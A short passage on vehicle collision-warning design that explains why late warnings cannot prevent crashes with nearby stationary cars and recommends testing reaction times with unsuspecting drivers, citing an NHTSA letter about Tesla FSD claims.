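A warning alone is not enough for obstacles that are already close. In the example requirement, the stationary car comes into range at 100 metres. At 25 m/s, a driver who needs 2 seconds to react can't stop within that distance, even if the warning is immediate.

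Testers should measure reaction times in a driving simulator or on a closed track, using ordinary drivers who don't expect a warning, because trained test drivers who know that the light is about to come on will react faster. Drivers' beliefs about the system also matter. NHTSA's letter quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who responded to a claim that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight by posting that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this may look up later than one who expects the cameras to fail in low sun.
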